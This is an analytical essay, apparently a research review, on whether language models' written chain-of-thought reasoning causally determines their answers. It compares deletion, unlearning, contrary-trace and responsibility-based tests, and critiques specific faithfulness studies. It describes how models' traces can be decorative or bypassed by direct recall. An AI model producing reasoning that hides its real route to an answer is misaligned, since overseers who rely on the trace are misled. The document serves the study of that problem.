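| Both needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either route suffices | 0 | 1 | undefined | 0 |
| Trace, with direct route as backup | 0 | 1 | undefined | 0 |
| Direct route, trace ignored | 0 | 1 | undefined | 0 |

The last three rows are now the same, so none of the four scores distinguishes a trace the model used but didn't need from one it ignored. The top two rows also match each other, although in one of them the trace leaves out part of what determined the answer.

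PS is undefined because the model never fails without the trace. Setting it to 1 by convention would credit a trace with producing the answer even if the model ignored it, and setting it to 0 would deny that credit to a trace that did produce the answer. Even if recall fails for one wording in 100, PS is 1 or 0 depending on what the model does with that one wording when given the trace.

The interventional test of sufficiency still has a value, but we can't infer anything about the content of a text from the fact that it passes. P(a | do(trace)) is 1 for the correct calculation, and it would also be 1 for any unrelated text that doesn't interfere with the model's ability to recall 102 directly. In practice, some texts would interfere. Cox and colleagues found that an argument for the opposite answer often changed answers that had stayed the same when the trace was deleted.

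This can affect real measurements. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* gave four reasoning models the opening steps of their own correct traces and forced them to answer immediately, to find the fewest steps each model needed to answer correctly. The median was one step in six of the eight combinations of model and mathematics benchmark. However, the count starts at one, so the procedure never tests an empty trace, and a model that could solve the problem from the question alone would also be recorded as needing one step.

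The paper then calculates redundancy as the share of steps that come after this point. A model that ignored a 23-step trace would score 1 − 1/23, or 96%. On school word problems, traces from the model QwQ-32B averaged 23 steps and 92.5% redundancy. The first step may have contained the idea that solved the problem in some cases and contributed nothing in others, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

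The informational reading of sufficiency and Jia and colleagues' test of completeness can't distinguish a model that used the written calculation from one that didn't, either. A trace that ends with "60 + 42 = 102" passes both in each case.

### Changes in confidence

Mueller considers the objection that these examples treat causation as all or nothing, while causation in neural networks is a matter of degree. For example, removing a redundant trace might lower the probability the model assigns to 102 without changing its answer.

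Measuring confidence can help, but how much depends on the scale. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the answer. Suppose the log-odds of the answer 102 start at −3, and the trace and the direct route each add 6.

| Routes available | Log-odds of 102 | Probability of 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 0.05 |
| One of them | 3 | 0.95 |
| Both | 9 | 0.9999 |

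Removing the trace when both causes are present lowers the probability by only 0.05, which an experimenter could easily dismiss as noise. The same trace would have raised the probability by 0.90 on its own. Mueller gives this kind of levelling off as a reason experiments miss redundant components. But the log-odds fall by the full 6 points, so an experimenter who measured them would see that the trace had contributed.

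This only works if the two routes add to each other. In the backup case, recall becomes active when the trace is missing and can fully replace the trace's contribution. The log-odds may then stay the same, as they would if the model had ignored the trace. Mueller also points out that researchers often set a minimum effect size for counting something as a cause, which turns a measurement in degrees back into a yes-or-no test.

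### Two arguments in one trace

The same difficulty arises within a trace, even when the model has no direct route. Suppose the model can't recall 17 × 6, but its trace contains two calculations, each counted as one step. The first adds 60 and 42 to get 102. The second checks this by subtracting three sixes from twenty sixes, which gives 120 − 18 = 102.

If an experimenter deletes only the addition or only the subtraction, the model can still get 102 from the other step. Deleting both changes the answer. PN is therefore 0 for each step but 1 for the two together. A researcher who tested the whole trace would conclude that it was necessary, while one who tested each step separately would conclude that no step was necessary.

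Deleting steps in pairs would reveal this redundancy, but detecting three sufficient arguments would require deleting three steps at once. A trace of 20 steps has 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. Mueller acknowledges that testing every combination is impractical and suggests searching for the important ones incrementally. Mueller also suggests adding a component where it is absent, as well as removing it where it is present.

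Redundancy also makes traces harder to shorten. A procedure that scores both calculations against the full trace and then deletes everything with a score of zero would remove both, and the model would lose the answer. Yu and colleagues avoid this by testing the steps in order. They alter a step and have a model rewrite everything after it so that the meaning differs from the original. When they alter the addition, the original subtraction therefore disappears too. If the model has no third method, the altered trace fails and they keep the addition. When they reach the subtraction, the addition still supplies 102, so they drop the subtraction. The shortened trace works, but it doesn't show whether the model had also used the subtraction.

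Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, designed a score that can detect some redundant steps. In their view, a step can matter by being necessary, sufficient or both. They slightly change the numbers in a step and measure how the model's confidence in its original answer changes. They test necessity with the earlier steps intact, and sufficiency with the numbers in the earlier steps changed as well. The step's score is the average size of the two effects. The model has to answer immediately after the step, so later steps have no influence.

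Suppose the model notices a faulty calculation and relies on the sound one. In the necessity test, the addition is intact, so changing the subtraction has an effect of 0. In the sufficiency test, the addition is faulty too, so the model gets 102 only if the subtraction is sound. The subtraction's effect there is 1, and its overall score is 0.5. The addition comes first, and the model must answer before it writes the subtraction, so if the addition is changed, the model no longer gets 102 in either test. The addition therefore scores 1. Deleting either calculation from the finished trace would have given it a necessity of 0.

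However, this method changes only the text of the trace. The question stays in the prompt, so if the model can always recall 102, its confidence never falls and every step scores 0. Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores decorative. On a set of competition mathematics problems, they found that more than 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 had scores of 0.005 or less. The model may have used some of these steps even though it could have answered without them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some causal pathways and describe it as a probe rather than a definitive test.

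Leo Gao's *shapley value attribution in chain of thought* (2023) proposes dividing the credit between steps instead. A step's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. Here, whichever calculation is added first raises the chance of 102 from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. The addition and the subtraction therefore each get a value of 0.5, which fits the intuition that both matter. A commenter objected that Shapley values assume the steps could come in any order, while order matters for a language model. In this trace, the subtraction checks the addition and always comes after it. If only the actual order counts, the addition gets all the credit.

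An experimenter can also create redundancy by accident. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* notes that removing a cause means giving a variable some other value, which may itself cause the outcome. This happens if a rewriting model replaces the addition with another correct way of calculating 17 × 6.

### The redundancy bound

Basu and Chakraborty (2026) accept in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* that a model with several routes to an answer could look as if its written reasoning had no effect on that answer. They try to rule out this explanation for very low scores, such as GPT-5.4's when it judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Deleting a single step of its reasoning changed the answer 0.1% of the time.

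Their argument starts from a model with k independent routes to the answer, each sufficient. Deleting one step can disrupt at most one of these routes, a share of 1/k. They infer that step necessity N, the share of deletions that change the answer, can't exceed 1/k:

N ≤ 1/k, and therefore k ≤ 1/N

Basu and Chakraborty state the second inequality in nearly this form, with 1/N rounded up. But when they substitute N = 0.001, they conclude that GPT-5.4 would need *at least* 1,000 independent routes to judge a review. They call this number implausible and reject redundancy as an explanation.

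The inequality gives only an upper limit on the number of routes. A necessity of 0.1% means that k can be at most 1,000, but it could plausibly be 2 or 5. To derive a minimum of 1,000, Basu and Chakraborty would need to show that necessity is at least 1/k, and the example of 17 × 6 refutes this. The trace with the addition and the subtraction contains two sufficient routes, so 1/k is 0.5, but the necessity of each step is 0 and would remain 0 if more routes were added.

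The mistake probably comes from confusing the share of routes that a deletion disrupts with the share of answers it changes. The two would be equal if the model picked one of its k routes at random and couldn't switch when a step on that route was missing. With 1,000 routes, deleting a step from one of them would then change the answer 0.1% of the time. But in such a model the other routes don't serve as backups, so the answer isn't overdetermined.

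Two routes to an answer can produce the observed 0.1% if one of them is slightly unreliable. Suppose GPT-5.4's trace is always enough to classify a review, and the model can also classify 999 of 1,000 reviews without the trace. Even if deleting any step made the trace useless, the answer would change for only one review in 1,000.

The experiment allowed such a direct route, because the prompt for a judgement after the deletion still contained the review. The prompt in the sufficiency test also contained the review, although it told the model to judge "based only on" a single step. GPT-5.4 gave its original answer in 98.2% of these tests, but this doesn't show that single steps were sufficient, since the model could have ignored the step and read the review.

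The bound is also misleading at higher values. MiniMax-M2.5 had a necessity of 37% on the same task, and Basu and Chakraborty infer about three routes from this, a number they consider plausible. But three fully sufficient routes would have given a necessity of 0. A necessity of 37% suggests that the model often had no complete backup for the step the experimenters deleted.

Once the inequality is corrected, this argument against redundancy no longer holds. The correction isn't evidence of redundancy, though, because a model that read the review and ignored its own steps would also have a necessity near zero.

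### Whether redundancy should count against a trace

One reply is that a redundant trace deserves its low score because the reader can't rely on it. Jia and colleagues take this position: they want the question to influence the answer only through the trace, and regard any influence that bypasses it as unfaithful.

Suppose the trace from the bank's loan model gives an applicant's low income as the reason for declining her loan, and that her income would be enough on its own for the model to decline it. Her postcode, which the model reads directly from the application, is a redundant cause that would also be enough. The trace gives a real reason for the refusal, but she would be wrong to infer from it that a higher income would change the decision. If she gets a better-paid job and applies again, the model will still decline her because of her postcode.

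Jia and colleagues therefore try to weaken direct routes from the prompt to the answer during training. In one method, the answer's tokens can't draw directly on the prompt while the model's parameters are being updated. In another, the model computes its answer as usual, but the training signal can't strengthen the direct connection. If this works, more of the information that determines the answer has to pass through the written reasoning.

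Penalising redundancy in general, however, would discourage the kind of double-checking that people value in careful work. Basu and Chakraborty propose to reward a model during training when deleting a randomly chosen step changes its answer. A trace that calculates 17 × 6 by addition and checks the result by subtraction would get no reward, because each calculation can replace the other, but the same trace without the check would be rewarded. The second calculation is in plain view, so it doesn't have the fault of the bank's trace, where the second route is hidden and uses information that the trace leaves out.

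One objection is that redundancy shouldn't count against a trace, because the trace may still describe reasoning that took place. Someone who knows that 17 × 6 is 102 can also work it out on paper, and the working accurately records what they did. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* similarly distinguishes whether a model generated a step in vain from whether the model can still reach the right answer without it, and measures only the second.

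Liu and colleagues build this reply into their definition by separating faithfulness from efficiency. For each step, and for the answer, they choose a minimal set of earlier steps from which it follows. If they choose the addition as the support for 102, the subtraction is off the path to the answer. Relying on the subtraction while writing the trace may then be inefficient, but need not be unfaithful. They measure unfaithfulness in the answer by how much the other steps help to predict the answer once the question and the chosen support are known. Because the addition already determines the answer, the subtraction does not improve the prediction, and the redundancy does not lower the trace's faithfulness.

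This definition still can't show that a model used a trace when the direct route always works. Liu and colleagues measure how much the steps help predict the answer once the question is known. If the question alone makes 102 certain, the steps can't improve the prediction, so the answer contributes zero to their measures whether the model used the addition, the subtraction or neither. The steps may still depend on one another as the text suggests, but that shows only that the model wrote the argument coherently.

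A trace with low scores may therefore still describe real reasoning, but the same defense could be made for every trace that a model ignores, since we would expect low scores in either case. Defending a particular trace this way requires separate evidence that the model used it, for example from cases where the direct route fails. Such evidence could show how the model reached its answer, but the loan applicant also needs to know whether a higher income would change the decision.

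## Whether tests in changed circumstances can tell redundant reasoning from unused reasoning

One way to test whether a model used a redundant trace is to disable the other causes of its answer and see whether changing the trace then changes the answer. If Billy doesn't throw, the bottle breaks only if Suzy does. Similarly, if a model can no longer recall 17 × 6, its answer should depend on the calculation in its trace, unless it never uses that calculation.

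Deleting single steps isn't enough to tell redundant reasoning from unused reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty found that Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on school word problems was 94 percentage points higher with written reasoning than without it, but deleting a single step changed its answer only about 1% of the time.

### Definitions that allow for redundancy

Suppose again that the model can't recall 17 × 6, and that it calculates 102 twice in its trace, once by adding 60 and 42 and once by subtracting 18 from 120. Deleting either calculation alone leaves the answer unchanged, so neither counts as a cause under a simple test of necessity.

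J. L. Mackie proposed in 1965 that a cause is often an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. His example was a short circuit that starts a house fire. The short circuit needs flammable material nearby, and something else could have burned the house down. The addition and the subtraction both fit this description. Each needs a model and a question to produce an answer, and together with them it is enough for 102, but neither combination is necessary because the other calculation would also work. However, Mackie also required that no other sufficient condition be present on the occasion. Under this requirement, neither calculation caused the answer, because the other was also present.

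The legal scholar Richard Wright's 1985 NESS test has no such requirement. It defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions, all of which were actually present. The addition is a cause because the question and the addition are enough for 102 without the subtraction, while the question alone is not. The subtraction is also a cause, because the question and the subtraction are enough without the addition.

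Pearl's notion of sustenance uses interventions instead of sets. The addition sustains the answer if the model keeps answering 102 whatever the experimenter does to the subtraction, and if changing the addition changes the answer for at least one version of the subtraction. Both calculations pass if the model needs only one sound calculation. But if the experimenter alters the subtraction to give 104 and the model answers 104, the addition fails the test, even though it would have been enough if the subtraction had been missing.

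Halpern and Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. As Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, set out the revised version, an event is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a contingency, meaning a way of setting some of the other variables, under which changing the event changes the outcome. If the event stays as it was, the outcome must survive the contingency. It must also survive if only some of those variables change, and if variables on the route from event to outcome return to their actual values.
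3. The event contains no superfluous part.

To apply this to the addition, the experimenter can choose the contingency in which the subtraction is missing. The model then answers 102 with the addition and fails without it, so the addition is a cause. The subtraction is also a cause, by the same argument with the roles reversed.

### Ready but unused

The definition is less helpful with preemption. In a causal model with only the two throws and the breaking of the bottle, both throws are causes, even if Suzy's rock arrived first. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues avoid this by adding variables for whether each rock hits. Billy's throw matters if Suzy doesn't throw. But the second condition requires the bottle to break in that case even when "Billy's rock hits" keeps its actual value, which is no. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock doesn't hit, the bottle stays whole, so Billy's throw is not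 a cause.

A researcher who edits only prompts and traces uses the simpler causal model, whose variables are the question, the trace and the answer. These variables don't distinguish whether the language model recalled 102 or took it from the trace. Under the definition, the trace is a cause if it would have supplied 102 when recall failed, even if the model recalled the answer this time and never used the trace. Disabling recall can therefore distinguish a trace the model could use from one it would ignore anyway, but it doesn't show that the model used the trace in the original run.

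### Which contingencies to allow

An experimenter who can freely choose contingencies can make an event look like a cause even when it had no effect on the outcome. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills the prisoner. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading the gun is a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C had not.

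The same thing can happen in a trace. Suppose the model writes "ten sixes are 60", abandons that approach, and gets 102 by subtraction. An experimenter could spoil the subtraction and write in the missing sentence, "add seven sixes, which are 42". The model would then need the opening sentence to reach 102, so the 2001 definition would count the abandoned sentence as a cause of the answer. The 2005 version also requires the answer to stay 102 when the experimenter spoils the subtraction without adding the missing sentence. If the model can't finish the addition without that sentence, the answer changes, and the opening sentence is not a cause. This suggests that experimenters can fairly disable other causes when they test a step, but shouldn't add support that the step never had.

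In 2015, Halpern proposed a further revision that only allows contingencies in which other variables keep their actual values. Under this version, the experimenter may not remove the subtraction to test the addition. The two calculations are then a cause only together, and each is part of that cause. Whether a single redundant step counts as a cause therefore depends on which version of the definition a researcher adopts.

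### Degrees of responsibility

If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, each voter's support is a cause of the victory under the definitions of 2001 and 2005, as it would be if the vote were 6 to 5. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a measure that distinguishes the two cases. Let k be the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the event. The event's degree of responsibility is then:

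responsibility = 1/(1 + k)

The degree is 0 if the event is not a cause. In the 6–5 election, each winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

When two calculations are redundant, removing one makes the other decisive. Each therefore has k = 1 and a degree of 1/2, whereas simple deletion gives each a score of 0. The table compares these scores with the Shapley value, which is a step's average contribution over all orders in which the steps can be added.

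| Steps in the trace | Effect of deleting one | Responsibility of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, both needed | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two steps, either enough | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three steps, any one enough | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| An idle step beside others | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value divides a fixed total of 1 among the steps, so two steps that the model needs together get the same credit as two that could replace each other. Responsibility distinguishes these cases, but it can be the same for steps whose Shapley values differ. Suppose the subtraction takes one sentence and the addition takes two, both of which the addition needs. One change is enough to make any of the three sentences decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. The Shapley value is 2/3 for the subtraction and 1/6 for each sentence of the addition. The subtraction's higher value reflects that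 it is enough by itself, although it gained credit only because the addition takes an extra sentence.

Degrees of responsibility are not probabilities, and the 11 voters' degrees add up to 11/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests 1/2ᵏ as an alternative. The alternative gives the same result for two redundant steps, but it gives each voter in the 11–0 election 1/32 instead of 1/6. There is some evidence that people judge responsibility in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment on responsibility within groups in which Chockler and Halpern's approach predicted participants' judgements better than a simple counterfactual test.

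In cases of preemption, the responsibility score depends on which contingencies are permitted. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy's throw a responsibility of 1/2, because stopping Billy's throw would make hers decisive. If the causal model has variables for the hits, however, an experimenter could let Billy throw and hold fixed that his rock doesn't hit. His rock didn't actually hit, so this counts as no change, and Suzy's responsibility would be 1. Chockler and Halpern note that we may want to exclude this contingency as unreasonable, because a perfectly aimed rock wouldn't miss. The same choice arises when a trace preempts recall. The trace's responsibility is 1 if an experimenter may hold fixed that the model didn't recall the answer, and 1/2 otherwise.

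Finding k, like deleting steps in groups, takes little computation only when k is small. If a trace of 20 steps states its result in eight of them, an experimenter must remove seven of the other 19 steps to make one statement of the result decisive, and there are 50,388 ways to choose seven steps from 19. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, deciding whether something is a cause under the 2005 definition is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient method.

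### The True Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues keep the cost down by testing each step in only two contingencies, with the earlier steps intact and with them faulty. Let s be the step, C the steps before it, and a the answer the model gives after its full trace. A prime marks a version in which the experimenter has changed the numbers. The score described earlier, which they call the True Thinking Score, is:

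TTS = ½ ( |P(a | C, s) − P(a | C, s′)| + |P(a | C′, s) − P(a | C′, s′)| )

Idealised cases give these values:

| Step | Effect with earlier steps intact | Effect with earlier steps faulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: earlier steps are also enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Jointly needed with earlier steps | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Decisive whatever came before | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two effects together distinguish all four cases, but the average gives redundant and jointly needed steps the same score.

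Zhao and colleagues studied 11 open models, from a Nemotron model with 1.5 billion parameters to Kimi-K2.6 with about a trillion. They used questions from three sets of mathematics problems (AMC, AIME and MATH) and from CommonsenseQA. They changed the numbers in a reasoning step by at most 3, and deleted steps that contained no numbers. For CommonsenseQA, where most of the reasoning is verbal, they had GPT-5 write subtly false versions of the steps instead.

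Most steps scored very low. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME, the average was about 0.03, with 6.4% of steps scoring above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. The share above 0.7 can undercount the steps that the model used. Neither effect can exceed 1, so a score above 0.7 requires an effect of more than 0.4 in both conditions. A perfectly redundant step, the kind that the second condition is meant to detect, scores only 0.5.

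Among steps in which the models appeared to check their work, about 12% of the Qwen model's and 21% of Nemotron's had low scores, below 0.005. In one example, the model found that the side of an octagon was 4.14 inches, then wrote "Wait" and recalculated with more decimal places. Changing the numbers in the recalculation had almost no effect, whether or not the earlier steps were sound. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model did not really check its answer.

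This conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. In the original trace, the check agreed with everything before it. When the experimenter changes the numbers in the earlier steps, one sound calculation contradicts a long run of faulty ones, and the model may follow the longer text. The experiment shows only which text the model follows when the two conflict.

A redundant step can also score 0 in both conditions, because testing only two contingencies can miss the one where the step matters. Suppose the trace first gets 102 by addition, then says that twenty sixes are 120, and then says in a separate sentence that we must take away 18. To test this last sentence, the experimenter changes 18 to 19. With the earlier steps intact, the model still gets 102 from the addition. With the earlier steps faulty, the addition gives 104 and the trace says twenty sixes are 122, so the model doesn't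 get 102 whether it takes away 18 or 19. The sentence scores 0, as an unused sentence would. If only the addition had been faulty, the answer would have depended on this sentence, so its responsibility is 1/2.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for a corresponding difference inside the models. They averaged a model's activations at steps that scored at least 0.9 and at steps that scored 0, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then added this direction to the Qwen model's activations at faulty steps it normally disregarded. On AIME, this changed the model's correct answer to a wrong one in 55.5% of cases, compared with 1.5% for a random direction of the same size. Subtracting the direction at faulty steps that had misled the model restored the right answer in 53.6% of cases, compared with 21.4% for a random direction. The gap was smaller for Nemotron, where subtracting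 the direction restored 91.2% of answers and subtracting a random one restored 76.5%.

Zhao and colleagues' direction worked better when they selected steps by both effects. On MATH, directions based only on the effect with earlier steps intact changed 10.0% and 41.6% of answers in the two tests, compared with 38.0% and 62.5% for directions based on the full score. The second condition therefore adds useful information. But a step that scores at least 0.9 must have an effect of at least 0.8 in both conditions, so they compared idle steps with steps that mattered in both. The results provide little evidence about steps that mattered only when the earlier ones failed.

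### Removing knowledge from the model

Editing the text still gives every step a score of 0 if the model can always recall the answer. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, changed the model instead. For each step of a trace, they trained a copy of the model to be less likely to produce the nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers in that step. They restricted the changes to a part of each layer that earlier research had linked to stored facts. Then they asked the altered copy the same question and had it answer without writing a trace.

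The unlearning tests covered four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of about 230 multiple-choice questions each. The results include only questions on which the original model gave the same answer with and without its trace. Depending on the model and dataset, 22% to 71% of traces had at least one step whose unlearning changed the answer. Among individual steps, 8% to 32% had this effect. When a copy that had changed its answer wrote a new trace, GPT-4o-mini judged that the new trace supported a different answer from the old one 67% to 94% of the time.

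This method only partly interferes with the direct route. On average, unlearning reduced the probability of the targeted step by between 19% and 72%. Tutek and colleagues didn't try to reduce it to zero, because that would probably have damaged the model's fluency. When the answer stayed the same, they allow for three explanations: unlearning may have missed the knowledge the model used, the model may have had several valid lines of reasoning, or the trace may have been unfaithful. Redundancy is therefore still a problem, now within the model's stored knowledge. For this reason, they treat their rates as a lower limit on faithfulness.

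Unlearning a step could also change answers by damaging the model more widely. To check for this, Tutek and colleagues asked each altered copy 20 other questions from the same dataset. On average, between 94.8% and 99.5% of those answers stayed the same, and scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by at most 0.3 points. Unlearning a step changed the answer to the question it came from at least three times as often as it changed answers to the other questions, so general damage is unlikely to explain most of the changes. Unlearning may still have damaged everything the model knew about a question's topic, which this check could miss because the other questions were mostly about different topics.

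Stronger unlearning changes more answers, including unrelated ones. Tutek and colleagues tripled the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the model, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions that require combining several facts. The share of traces with a changed answer rose from 33% to 87%, but the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same fell from 95% to 79%. They report a correlation of about 0.93 between how thoroughly unlearning suppressed a step and how often answers changed, and interpret it as a sign that the traces were generally faithful. The damage to unrelated answers could account for part of that correlation, since it increased at the same time.

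Even a clear result would not show that the model used its trace, because the altered copy answers without one. Suppose a model's trace includes the statement that bookstores sell magazines, and unlearning this fact changes the model's immediate answer. The trace then correctly described knowledge that the immediate answer depended on, but the model might still not have used the written sentence. This is valuable evidence for a reader who wants an accurate description of the model's reasons. To find out whether the text could also lead the model to the answer, an experimenter would have to give the original trace to the altered copy and see whether the original answer returned.

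### Traces for a different answer

An experimenter can also leave recall working and give the model a trace that contradicts it. Suppose a model can always recall the answer to 17 × 6, and the experimenter replaces its trace with one that gives 7 × 6 as 52 and the total as 112. If the model answers 112, it used the trace instead of the answer it could recall. Deleting the trace would not have shown this, because the model would have answered 102 from the question alone.

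Tutek and colleagues ran a milder version for comparison. They had GPT-4o-mini introduce a mistake into one step at a time, kept the other steps and asked the tested model for an answer. They again used only questions that the model answered the same way with and without its trace, so deleting the whole trace would not have changed any of the answers. But a mistake in at least one step changed the answer for 16% to 65% of traces. Many traces that a deletion test would classify as unnecessary therefore contained text that could influence the model.

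The experimenter still has to find out which part of the text had this influence. Garcia's small models often copied the final line of a solution, so a trace that ends with "112" may change the answer even if its argument has no effect. A control text that states 112 without any calculation would help to separate the effect of the final line from the effect of the argument.

In principle, a contrary trace and a test with recall disabled can together distinguish cases that look identical under deletion. Suppose the direct route normally always works:

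| How the model originally got 102 | Original trace, recall disabled | Contrary trace, recall working |
|---|---|---|
| From the trace, with recall as backup | 102 | 112 |
| From recall, with the trace as backup | 102 | 102 |
| From recall, and it never uses the trace | not 102 | 102 |

With recall disabled, the model answers 102 if it can use the trace, but not if it always ignores it. The contrary trace shows whether the model follows the text or its recall when both are available. If the model originally combined the two, its answer would depend on which was stronger.

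The table's conclusions hold only if the model behaves in the altered runs as it did in the original, and it may not. A model that normally recalls products might use the text when the two disagree, and so answer 112 as if it had relied on the trace in the original run. A model that reads its working carefully might detect that seven sixes are not 52 and answer 102, as if it had ignored the trace. Unlearning could also make a model rely on text it previously skipped. In each case, the experimenter would correctly observe the model's behavior after the change but draw the wrong conclusion about the original run.

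To rule this out, researchers need to measure inside the model, during the original run, where the answer came from. Zhao and colleagues' direction is one candidate for this measurement. Adding it at a step increased the model's attention to that step, meaning that the model drew more on those tokens when it computed what came next. But they used the direction to alter runs. To use it to interpret an unaltered run, researchers would first have to show that the model's activation along it differs between a step that supplied the answer and one that was only available as a backup.

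## Whether necessity and sufficiency should be asked of each step or of the whole text

If a trace is enough to produce the answer, researchers usually count that in its favour. Basu and Chakraborty count it against a trace when a single sentence is enough. Their score combines step necessity, the share of single-sentence deletions that change the answer, with step sufficiency, the share of sentences that produce the original answer when shown alone:

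score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If deleting two of six sentences changes the answer, and one of the six is enough by itself, the score is 2/6 × (1 − 1/6), or 0.28.

The score is compatible with requiring the whole trace to be sufficient. In a chain of reasoning, each sentence supplies something the others lack, so only the whole text is sufficient. If any single sentence is sufficient, even one that only restates the question, the model is probably getting the answer from something other than the written reasoning.

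### Where the two levels disagree

Suppose a model can add but can't multiply, and someone asks it for 17 × 6. The table compares three traces that this model might use, and one that a different model ignores because it can recall the answer, 102.

| Trace | Necessity of the whole | Step necessity | Step sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ten sixes are 60", "seven sixes are 42" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
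| The same, then "60 + 42 = 102" | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| An addition and a subtraction, each giving 102 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Any trace, ignored | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second trace adds only the sum to the first, but its score is 0 instead of 1. The model can still read the sum if the experimenter deletes either multiplication, and it can add 60 and 42 again if the sum is deleted. Most written solutions repeat their earlier results in this way, so deleting sentences from a finished text understates how much the model relied on each one while writing the next. *Project Ariadne* reduces this problem by having the model rewrite everything after the altered step.

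The score also penalises a decisive step. Suppose a trace consists of an idle remark and the one fact the model was missing. The fact is both necessary and sufficient, so its PNS is 1. But the trace scores only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and would score 0 without the idle remark.

A step can also be necessary when the whole trace is not. A model might recall the answer, 102, when it has no trace, but continue from a trace when it has one. If the experimenter deletes "seven sixes are 42" from the first trace, such a model might add 60 and 7 and answer 67. Testing individual steps therefore can't replace testing the whole trace, or vice versa.

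### Sixteen models, one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models at temperature zero on up to six tasks each: judging film reviews, solving school word problems, sorting news by topic, and answering questions on medicine, everyday knowledge and school science. After each edit, they asked the model the question again, giving it the remaining text. This needs no access to a model's internals and costs one or two dollars per model and task, so they could include models whose weights companies don't release.

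These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Word problems: necessity | Word problems: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
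| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |

On the word problems, o4-mini scores 0.86 and Claude Opus 4.6-R scores 0.005.

They also compared each model's accuracy with and without written reasoning, and sorted 22 pairings of model and task by the two results. In seven pairings, which they call genuine reasoning, the trace raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points and deleting a step changed the answer more than 20% of the time. In six, which they call scaffolding, the trace raised accuracy but single steps rarely mattered. The other nine, which they call decorative, met neither threshold. No pairing had steps that mattered but a trace that didn't help. They take this as support for the scheme because they think steps can matter only if the trace helps. But steps could also matter when a trace corrects some answers and spoils others, which can leave accuracy unchanged. This may have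 happened on the logic questions in Lanham and colleagues' study.

Kimi-K2.5 is the clearest case of scaffolding. It solved 2% of the word problems without a trace and 96% with one. Its PN for correct answers is therefore at least 1 − 0.02/0.96, or 0.98, while its step necessity is about 0.01. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the model needed the trace as a whole but almost never needed any particular sentence. Both can be true because Kimi's traces averaged between five and six sentences, and the rest of the text could make up for whichever one was missing, as in the second and third rows of the first table.

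Basu and Chakraborty conclude that people can trust a model in this mode for its answers but not for its explanations, because the specific steps are arbitrary. That doesn't follow from the test. The trace that ends with "60 + 42 = 102" explains the answer correctly, even though the model still reaches that answer when any one sentence is removed.

### Problems with the measurements

Kimi's results give a reason to doubt the 94-point figure. It solved 2% of the word problems with no reasoning, but gave its original answer 90.9% of the time when shown a single sentence from its trace. Many sentences in a solution only repeat a number from the question or do an intermediate calculation, so it is hard to see how nearly every one could make this much difference by itself.

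Kimi's accuracy on film reviews was 3% without reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty tried three wordings of the instruction to answer directly, got 0% with each, and concluded that the model can't judge a review without reasoning. But guessing between the two possible answers would be right about half the time, so it's more likely that Kimi's replies were empty or that the script couldn't parse them. The example still shows how a whole trace can be necessary when no single step is, but this may not be true of Kimi.

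The same fault could have produced o4-mini's excellent score. When o4-mini was given the review and one sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time, although guessing would have matched it about half the time. Reordering the sentences changed its answer in 91% of cases. If the script counts unreadable replies as changed answers, they raise necessity and lower sufficiency, which pushes the score towards 1.

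This happened at least once during the study, when an early version of the script misread Claude's replies on news topics and gave Claude an accuracy of 27% and a step necessity of 73%. After the correction, the figures were 86% and 3.5%. Nemotron-Ultra's published results on medical questions also combine low accuracy (26%) with high necessity (73%), though no fault is known in that case.

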